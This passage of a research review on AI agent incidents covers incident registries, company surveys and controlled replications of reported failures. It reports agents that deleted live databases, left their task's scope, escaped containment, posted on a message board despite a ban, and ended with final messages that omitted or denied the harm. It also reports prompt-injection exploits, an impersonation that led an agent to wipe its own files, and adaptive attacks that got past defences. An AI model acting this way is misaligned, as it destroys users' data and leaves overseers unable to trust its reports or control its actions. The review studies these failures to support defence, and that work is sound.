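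This fits Grossman's prediction that many of the risks experts warn about will cause little real loss, but the warnings may still have been necessary. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak before either became public, so attackers had little chance to copy them. Without those fixes, the losses might have been much larger.

Newer models may be another reason. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce EchoLeak or the GitHub leak on any model they tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the injected requests as attacks and refused them. However, these tests mostly used known attacks, and a real attacker can write new text for a new model.

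Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot to conceal its source, and ShadowLeak's outgoing request never passed through the victim's computer. The service provider may be the only party with records of such a theft, so a lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that none occurred.

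## Incident registries and surveys: what has been counted

Case reports show what agents can do, but not which failures are typical. To find out, two research groups have collected hundreds of public reports and sorted them by cause and outcome. Others have surveyed companies that use agents or inspected the products themselves.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it that established the event. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see them, checked them all. This check may have caught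 mistakes, but it does not show how often two people would independently choose the same label.

A record can cover a single event, a whole campaign or one vulnerability. A malicious package that thousands of people downloaded therefore counts as one record, the same as a single deleted database.

Kumar and colleagues also labelled how each event became public, and this label almost determines whether anyone was harmed:

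| Route to disclosure | Meaning | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | Failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Weakness in a released product that its finder reported | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Exploit shown by researchers | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. That share depends mainly on how many vulnerabilities researchers publish. If they published 200 more without known victims, it would fall to 27%, even if agents were no safer. A single publisher can also change the share. One independent research site, Embrace The Red, is the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. None of the 75 involves realized harm, so excluding them raises the share in this group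 from 24% to 31%.

The same problem affects an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Among those 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. Most of the apparent effect disappeared when Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares with realized harm were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous.

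The registry gives no estimate of failure rates because its compilers do not know how many agents are in use or how many runs ended without trouble, and companies seldom report a safeguard that worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguard performed. The registry therefore cannot show whether protections added after release work better or worse than limits set beforehand.

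Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data. Their finding that published exploits rarely hurt anyone would not obviously help a security company sell its products. Their other main argument, that existing tests neglect accidents, fits their interests better, because they also use the registry to generate scenarios for testing agents.

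### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues compiled the ROGUE-AI catalogue to choose incidents they could replicate. They collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, verified 244, and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

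Of these 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, through accidents as well as attacks. Researchers demonstrated another 89 on released products. The remaining 38 came from vendors' evaluations or from threat reports about attack campaigns. Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections.

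| Root cause | What went wrong | All eligible incidents | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Agent followed text from an untrusted source | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | High-impact action without a normal limit or confirmation | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Agent left the scope of its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
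| Instruction disregard | Agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | Malicious components, invented facts and others | 30 | 9 |

Data loss was the most common harm in real-world use, with 32 incidents. There were 10 incidents of data disclosure and 10 containment breaches, in which an agent escaped its restricted environment. Coding agents were responsible for 21 of the 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target, perhaps because developers often give them a command line on a machine that can also reach live systems.

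The table understates the role of authority because the labellers gave each incident one root cause and chose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. For example, they classified the DataTalks.Club deletion as a wrong target, although the agent could delete the course platform only because it had the owner's cloud access. Most of the recorded harm came from agents that could do more than their tasks required, which is what supporters of secure design would expect.

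Two language models from different vendors assigned the labels, and a third resolved any differences. One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. When a model labelled the 72 harmful incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, its label for whether there was an attacker matched the original in 66. Even if the other six all had attackers that the original labels missed, 56 of the 72 (78%) would still have had no attacker.

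Eligible incidents with an attacker increased from 50 in 2025 to 59 between January and October 2026, while those without an attacker increased from 13 to 77. More people were using agents by then, and journalists and researchers were paying more attention to them, so the increase does not show that agents had become more accident-prone.

### Why the two collections disagree about attackers

Only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI involved an attacker, but Kumar and colleagues recorded slightly more cases of harm from attacks (92) than from safety failures (87). The 87 include 43 cases involving autonomous physical machines that do not use generative AI. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 44 cases of realized harm came from attacks and 34 from safety failures.

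Different inclusion rules probably explain much of this disagreement. Kumar and colleagues include agents operated by attackers, whereas Wang and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners. A criminal who uses a coding agent to break into companies would therefore count only in the registry. The periods covered also differ. ROGUE-AI starts in 2025 and includes October 2026, so accidents from 2026 make up a larger share of it.

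ROGUE-AI's rule is more useful to a company deciding how to secure its own agents, because the company has no control over the design of a criminal's agent. The finding that most recorded harm had no attacker applies to agents working for legitimate owners, not to every harmful event in which somebody used an agent.

### Why demonstrated attacks and recorded harm differ

Both collections contain many demonstrated exploits that are not known to have hurt anyone. Researchers' incentives help explain why there are so many demonstrations. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that 18 of 30 prominent agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher can earn money or recognition by reporting a working attack to such a programme, but probably gains less by reporting that an agent might delete the wrong folder. Tests have a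 similar bias towards attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases for agents in InjecAgent involved an injected instruction. However, these incentives do not explain why so few injections have caused recorded harm.

Concealment may hide many attacks, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Of the 76 injections that researchers demonstrated in ROGUE-AI, 44 disclosed data, which a victim may never notice. But another 27 changed systems without authorisation, and victims should notice at least some such changes. If criminals were using injection widely, more than two harmful cases would probably have come to light, unless they used it almost entirely to steal data.

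Press interest may inflate the count of accidents, since an agent deleting a database makes a good story, but a successful attack on a well-known product would also be news. Wang and colleagues relied on news coverage alone for only 29 of their 199 incidents, although journalists may have drawn attention to some of the others. They also describe a study in which Hasan and Biswas examined 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and found 547 operational safety failures. Users file these reports themselves, so accidents are not just a product of media attention. Bug reports are unlikely to reveal secret attacks, though, so they cannot show how common accidents are relative to attacks.

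Defences such as the early fixes to EchoLeak and ShadowLeak seem to have prevented some harm. Newer models also resist many known injections. When Wang and colleagues tested five current models against replications of twelve public exploits, harm occurred in 2 of 180 sessions. The malicious text reached the models in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the low rate of harm was not simply due to the models never seeing it.

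Criminals may also have easier options. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry, and reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software to sophisticated attacks on AI models. The studies it cites as evidence are from 2023 and 2024, before companies used agents as widely as they do now, and an injected email can be much simpler than the attacks those studies addressed. If criminals are avoiding prompt injection because they have easier options, it could become more common once those options become harder or agents control more valuable things.

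The evidence suggests that incentives produced many of the demonstrations, and that early fixes and easier alternatives kept the number of recorded attacks low. Nobody knows how many thefts remain hidden. The counts justify protecting agents against accidents now, but they don't justify removing protections against injection, since those protections may be part of why so few attacks have been recorded.

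### How companies restrict their agents

Attackers also need an opportunity, and many companies limit it by using agents mainly internally. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. The main users were employees for 52% of these systems and outside customers for 40%.

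Most teams also limited their agents' autonomy. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams described workflows whose overall sequence they had fixed in advance. One team's agent could investigate a fault and write a bug report but could not change the production system. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

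These restrictions are architectural controls, but the teams had often adopted them to make the agents reliable. The people interviewed said they put quality and correctness ahead of security and expected the same restrictions to provide security too. This may be optimistic, because 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data, which a read-only agent can still disclose. A limit of ten steps does not prevent serious damage either, since the PocketOS agent deleted the production volume with a single request.

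Pan and colleagues found participants partly through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. They studied systems that had reached users, so teams that had withdrawn an agent after an accident were unlikely to take part. Their main results describe how careful teams work but do not include a count of incidents.

Commercial products are often less restricted. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents as of the end of 2025, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They found that users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, could not easily intervene once a task had started. Four of the 30 agents worked autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Summer Yue's attempts to stop her mail assistant from her phone show why users need a reliable way to intervene.

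Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, which covered 30 agents with eight entries each. They found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. A developer may have a safeguard it has not described, so an empty entry does not prove that the safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents replied with substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so a documented safeguard might not work.

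Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, but this figure counts both actual harm and vulnerabilities that researchers found. It is a better measure of public scrutiny than of the share of agents that have caused harm.

Staufer and colleagues also looked at 13 platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. For seven of these, the documentation described guardrails the customer could set up but no sandbox or other containment. After the vendor releases such a platform, the customer has to decide what the agent can access. Security design is therefore partly the customer's job, and the vendor can help mainly by making the narrowest permissions the default.

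Anthropic studied tool calls by agents in use instead of surveying companies. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, software engineering accounted for 49.7% of the calls, and finance and accounting for 4%. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million. Many of those may be harmless, such as sending an email the user wanted sent. The large share of software engineering may help explain why coding agents dominate ROGUE-AI. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm.

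### Where the 65% figure comes from

Headlines in 2026 were much more alarming. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed IT and security professionals online and received 418 responses. It announced in a press release on 21 April that 65% of respondents had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

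The release does not quote the question or define an incident, and other descriptions vary. Token Security's account of a webinar about the results refers to security incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include automation that most people would not call an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* applied the finding to two thirds of organisations, but the survey counted individual respondents. The release does not explain how the Alliance recruited them, and people who had already had trouble with agents may have been more willing to answer.

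According to the release, incidents led to data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%), and no respondent reported having no material business impact. The last finding can only apply to people who reported an incident. If the 61% refers to the same group, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed. Near misses are common in security, so it would be surprising if all of the roughly 270 people who reported an incident had suffered a material impact. Either the questionnaire led respondents to leave out minor events, or they interpreted "impact" very broadly.

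A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, announced five days earlier, gave a lower figure, with 47% of respondents reporting a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, another company that sells agent security, commissioned that survey, which had 445 respondents according to Claw Times. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 18 percentage points between random samples of this size, so differences in wording, timing or recruitment are more likely explanations. Any of these could matter more than sampling error, which would be about five points for a random survey of 418 people.

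The Zenity survey also shows how much the count depends on what respondents call an incident. While 47% reported a security incident, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, so some respondents must have seen an agent exceed its permissions without considering it a security incident. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* asked executives more broadly about "AI-related security issues or close calls", which includes AI systems that are not agents and events in which nothing bad happened.

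The surveys also suggest that companies miss incidents. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they did not know about, and they are unlikely to have counted every mistake those agents made. Only 11% said their organisation automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope, while 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry. If these answers are accurate, most companies rely on people to catch problems, even where code could block the action. But each survey emphasises a problem that its sponsor sells products to solve, so the figures are best treated as signs that many security teams are familiar with incidents.

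### The missing number: incidents per unit of use

None of these sources gives the number of incidents per task, tool call or hour of use. Even an accurate figure of 65% would not supply it. Suppose that every organisation runs its agents n times a year and that each run has the same independent probability p of causing an incident. Then

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.65

For small p, this gives p ≈ 1.05/n. At 1,000 runs a year, about one run in 950 causes an incident, and at a million runs a year, about one in 950,000 does. The survey result would be the same in both cases, although the second agent would be a thousand times safer per run.

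A registry lists incidents but not how much each product was used, so its counts don't show whose agents are safer. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Microsoft's in 11. Wang and colleagues think these totals probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

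OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents comes closest to providing a rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, in tens of millions of runs. An alert does not necessarily mean that harm occurred, and agents inside an AI company may behave differently from those its customers use.

A useful incident rate would require counts of incidents and use for the same agents over the same period. It should also separate different kinds of action, because it is hard to judge the risk of a deletion from a million file searches. Model providers and hosting companies have many of the necessary records, but a provider may see only that its model requested a deletion, and not whether the deleted data mattered to the customer, which the customer knows.

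Better incident reports would help identify the causes of failures, even if the failure rate remained unknown. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely include the model version, the standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that preceded the harmful step. Pustozerova and colleagues note that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents, and recommend recording what the agent read and remembered, which tools it used, whose permissions it had, and how much autonomy it had in practice. These records can contain personal data and trade secrets, so an organisation would have to keep more detail than it publishes.

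The law covers only part of this gap. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a security compromise alone does not trigger this duty, so a flaw such as EchoLeak need not be reported unless it causes the kind of harm the Act defines. The Act also requires logs for high-risk systems, but it does not specifically require them to record tool calls or changes to an agent's memory, and the minimum retention period is six months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its oldest known intrusion, so a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then.

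Aviation incident reporting is a possible model for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe European rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and protect people who report from punishment. Companies might disclose more near misses under similar rules for agents. But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen. Regulators would still need separate figures on how much people use agents.

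## Experiments on what makes agents cause harm

Incident counts show which failures people report, but not what caused them. To test causes, Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents on isolated machines, with and without the suspected hazard, and had several models attempt the same task in each version.

### Turning a report into an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat a report as a claim with five parts: a task T, an environment E, a hazard H, an action a* and a harm h. The claim is that an agent given T in an environment with H takes a*, which leads to h. If the hazard really is a cause, harm should be more common with it than without it. For a model M, the difference is

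τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here Pr[h | do(H)] is the probability of harm when the experimenters include the hazard, and Pr[h | do(¬H)] is the probability when they leave it out. The "do" means that the experimenters set the condition rather than observed it. Comparing real companies would separate the causes less well, because a company whose tests use the live database may also hand out broad credentials. If a model caused harm in 9 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, the estimated effect would be 0.6.

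The version without the hazard is called the matched control. It keeps whatever makes the action attractive and removes only what makes it harmful. A replication has to meet five conditions:

- An agent can cause the harm when the hazard is present.
- No agent can cause it in the control.
- The two versions differ only in the hazard.
- An agent that does the task in an ordinary way comes across the hazard.
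- Every element comes from the report or a primary source, apart from neutral details that fill gaps.

Under the last condition, builders may not add a rule, a threat or a hint, because any of these could change the decision they want to study.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the replications, and a model from another vendor reviewed each one. Ordinary code then checked the final state of files, database rows, sent mail or account balances to determine whether harm had occurred, without using the agent's own description of what it had done.

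### The Replit rebuild

In the Replit replication, the agent works offline in a container, which is a sealed-off environment on one computer. Its standing instructions declare a code freeze. A harmful session goes like this:

1. The user reports that the executive search in a demo application is broken.
2. The agent looks through the project's files. One of them, the README, states that the preview, test and live versions share a database.
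3. The agent edits the code and runs `make test` to check its fix.
4. The test setup recreates the table of executives in the shared database, which wipes 1,206 live records.

In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them does no damage. The user's request and the freeze are the same, and running the tests is just as natural.

The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results differed widely between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in this experiment, even when Wang and colleagues later ran another 60 sessions.

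The replication also differs from the original event in how the data was lost. Lemkin's agent reportedly ran a command that changes the database directly, after its queries had come back empty. In the replication, the data disappears as a side effect of testing. The result is good evidence that a shared database can cause data loss during routine work, but it does not explain why Lemkin's agent ran that command.

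### How often the models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times on every version of each replication. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. One replication was based on a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. In this replication, the models used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 control sessions.

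The low rate in the controls was largely guaranteed, because before testing any model, the researchers ran a deliberately reckless script in each control and required that it do no harm. The informative figure is therefore how often a model took the harmful step when the hazard was present. The controls still illustrate a possible fix. A company can make the same change by giving its tests a temporary database, without altering the agent.

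Every session with the hazard contained a trap that had already caught an agent or that an attacker had set. Most ordinary tasks presumably contain no such trap, so these percentages do not measure how often agents fail in production.

| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
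| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Any attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| Untrusted instruction (prompt injection) | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 27% | 27% | 45% | 21% | 28% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
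| Instruction disregard | 8 | 23% | 30% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

All five models caused more harm in the replications without an attacker than in those of prompt injection. The difference was 26% versus 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But when attacks of all kinds are included, three of the five models did slightly or clearly worse with an attacker than without one, mainly because of malicious components.

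Three sessions per version is a small sample, so Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications 30 more times each with GPT-5.6-luna. The model caused harm in the same replications as before and in no others. The rates were less stable. In a replication about unapproved wiki edits, the model had caused harm in 1 of 3 sessions, and it did so in 12 of the 30 new ones.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of hazard sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. The rest could not be compared because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error removed 15 more. Testing a model on the whole collection costs between $0.54 and $47, so a vendor could afford to repeat the test before each release.

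### The environment, the model and the product

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications and none did in 51. In the other 39, some models caused harm and others didn't. The root cause explained 18% of the variation, so two incidents with the same root-cause label could still have very different harm rates.

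Wang and colleagues ran every model in the same simple program, so their main results cannot show how much a company's choice of agent product matters. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding agent products on 500 harmless tasks and recorded whether the agents did things outside the task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the file.

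Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask the user before continuing. Models within the same product differed by at most 15.9 percentage points. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, although Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Qu and colleagues turned off permission gates, so the results describe agents running without step-by-step supervision. A person also rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the scoring program were false alarms, all in one category of scenario. Neither problem seems likely to explain the large gap between Claude Code and OpenHands.

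### Warnings, rules and safer routes

Removing a hazard shows that it mattered, but not why the model failed to avoid it. To learn why, Wang and colleagues left the hazard in place and changed one other thing at a time. They used 7 to 11 replications per model, all chosen because that model had caused harm in at least two of its three original sessions, so the harm rates in these experiments are much higher than the overall rates.

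| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note with the fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Note with the fact and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe way to do the task available | 67% to 100% |
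| Safe way named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit case, the full warning states that the tests drop the production database. The irrelevant note, which had the same length and position, had almost no effect, so the benefit came from the warning's content rather than from interrupting the model or lengthening its prompt. Naming the consequence also mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions when given the fact alone.

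Providing a safe alternative did little to reduce harm unless the user pointed it out. For example, when a project included a second test command that used a temporary database, the models usually still took the more direct route. Removing pressure from the request also reduced harm, especially with the two GPT models, and brought it down to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol.

The warning is limited as a general safeguard because somebody has to know about the hazard to describe it. A developer who knows that the tests drop the live database can usually give them a different one, which makes the warning unnecessary. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company cannot remove quickly or that a tool can detect automatically. For instance, a file tool could detect that a photo is only an empty placeholder for a copy stored online. Even then, the model has to heed the warning, whereas confirmation by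 a simulated user and data-flow tracking left no harm in the researchers' separate tests of defences.

Most of the harm still occurred when a rule was repeated, perhaps because the models did not connect the rule with what they were about to do. An agent can accept a code freeze and still run the tests, because running tests doesn't normally change a live system.

A more specific instruction may work better. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Without this block, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped was 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points higher, depending on the model. With GLM-4.6, the share rose from zero to 17.1%. But in the larger set of scenarios, which also varied the style of the request and the files in the folder, the effect for that model was only 2.6 points.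 Stating the scope clearly takes little effort and seems to help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Choosing the harmful step again

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes in individual sessions. They took 208 sessions that ended in harm, stopped each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. Then they made a single edit, such as removing the request for the step, adding a warning, or deleting third-party text, and had the model choose five more times. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect.

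This test is strict because, with five choices before an edit and five after, the intervals separate only if harm falls from five out of five to zero. At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of these 118, either the task had called for the harmful step or the agent had not seen the hazard.

Repeating the rule removed the harm in 32 sessions, 13 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deleting an attacker's text removed it in 13 sessions. In six sessions, a warning worked only when it was in the most recent tool output, and in 19 it worked only when it came earlier in the session. An operator who relies on warnings would therefore do well to put one in both places.

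In another 42 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when the latest tool output described the hazard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15; each had 49 harmful sessions in total. The test ignores partial improvements, so some of these models may have responded slightly to the warning, but a company using them would be unwise to rely on warnings alone. Another 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated.

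### What the agents noticed and reported

The transcripts are consistent with agents often missing the hazard. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. The agent's text did not identify the hazard before it acted in any of the 164 sessions, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. Because a model did the review, these counts are less reliable than the ones that code produced from files and database rows.

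The agents' final messages often omitted or denied the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. If it doesn't know that its tests emptied a live table, it will probably report that it fixed the search and that the tests passed. Either way, the message gives the user no reason to check the database while a backup is still fresh.

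### A message board for agents that were stuck

Most of the replications involve a single agent, but the Hugging Face intrusion began with many agents working together. Wang and colleagues recreated only that first stage, running 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note in their workspace, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it.

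Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for one, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

In another version, the prompt forbade agents from messaging each other, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This share is higher than in the version without the ban, but the increase may not be due to the ban, because the prompt also included a sentence about scoring, which the incident reports do not mention and which may have added pressure. The ban failed to stop most of the agents, whereas leaving the board out of the configuration stopped all of them.

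No agent got its key, because none of the agents holding keys opened the board. The rebuild also left out the escape from the test environment, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems. It therefore supports only one part of the account of events at Hugging Face, that agents with an impossible task will look for help on a channel nobody assigned to them.

### How far to trust the replications

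Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but the five models in the main tests caused harm in only 57 (53%). Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of the remaining 51 without any changes. Another 16 produced harm after the researchers allowed more steps, restored a missing detail of the product or removed something the report had not mentioned. They made the same changes to the controls, but repeated attempts still give harm more chances to occur. The 53% is therefore a better guide to how many of the reported mistakes those five models still make.

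Twelve replications never produced the harm. Seven of these involved deletions or cloud servers, including versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club incidents. The reports on these cases omit most of what the agent had read and done beforehand, so a failed replication does not show that the reports are wrong. GPT-5.6-luna also deleted nothing in 30 sessions meant to recreate the deletion of Summer Yue's mail.

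The result for any single incident is less certain than the overall pattern. To check their method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. When the hazard was present, harm occurred at similar rates in the new set (11 of 30 sessions) and the original set (11 of 33). But the two sets agreed on whether an incident had repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. In 7 of the 108 replications, the control differed from the incident version in other ways besides the hazard.

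Another limit is that, although the deletion tests used a real command line, most of the mail services, wallets and cloud accounts were imitations written in Python. To see whether real products behave differently, the researchers ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code unattended on ten of the deletion and coding incidents. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, far below the overall rates. The same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions when the researchers ran them on the same ten incidents in their own program, so the lower rates are mostly due to the choice of incidents rather than the products.

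All the harm in the two products came from one replication, in which a Mac had moved a user's files to online storage and left empty placeholders behind. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Comparing the copies with the originals would not have revealed the problem, because the copies would have matched the empty placeholders.

### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave up controls for realism in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, they set up six OpenClaw agents with their own virtual machines, email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers could talk to them, make requests and try to break them.

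One researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after she pressed it further, it reset its entire local email setup and reported the secret as deleted. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup. Another agent refused to give a stranger its owner's social security number, but it handed over the number and bank details when the stranger asked for the full text of the emails.

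The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an impersonation attempt made in two channels. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the agent Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its own memory and configuration files and reassign administrator access. This suggests Ash relied on the conversation, rather than a fixed check, to recognise its owner. But one attempt in each channel cannot show how often either outcome would occur.

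Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to prove that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how common they are. They distinguish faults that better engineering could fix from those that may require a different kind of system. For example, giving Ash its owner's permanent ID would have made the impersonation harder, and an owner can do that on an agent already in use. They consider prompt injection a deeper problem.

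Even with complete logs, the facts were hard to establish. According to the paper, two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other's messages kept doing so for at least nine days. On the study's website, Shapira (2026) writes that the exchange lasted about one hour and that the agents ended it themselves. A researcher had used Claude Code to check the website's text against the logs, so the shorter figure may be a correction, but the website does not explain the difference.

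The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash rejected more than 14 variants of injected or disguised instructions, and other agents refused to tamper with stored email or to believe that their owner's account had been stolen. Persuasion over a longer conversation was more effective. After Ash named several researchers in a public post without asking them, one of them used this real mistake to extract one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. In the two replications of persuasion by Wang and colleagues, no model caused harm in the version with the hazard, but those sessions followed a fixed script and ended after a set number of steps. A person can drop an approach that isn't working and try another. For example, several researchers had failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them thought of opening a new channel.

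## Experiments on defences: added layers and limits on authority

Most of the experiments described so far left the agents unprotected. Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of their replications with one to three defences, taken from the incident report or the vendor's own fix. For 25 of them they wrote an adaptive variant, which reaches the same harm by a route chosen with knowledge of the defence. The totals for their five models were:

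| Kind of defence | Examples | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Rule in the prompt, marked-up text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | Allowlist, scoped credential, spending cap | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| User confirmation | Simulated user approves each action | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | Blocking data by its origin | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

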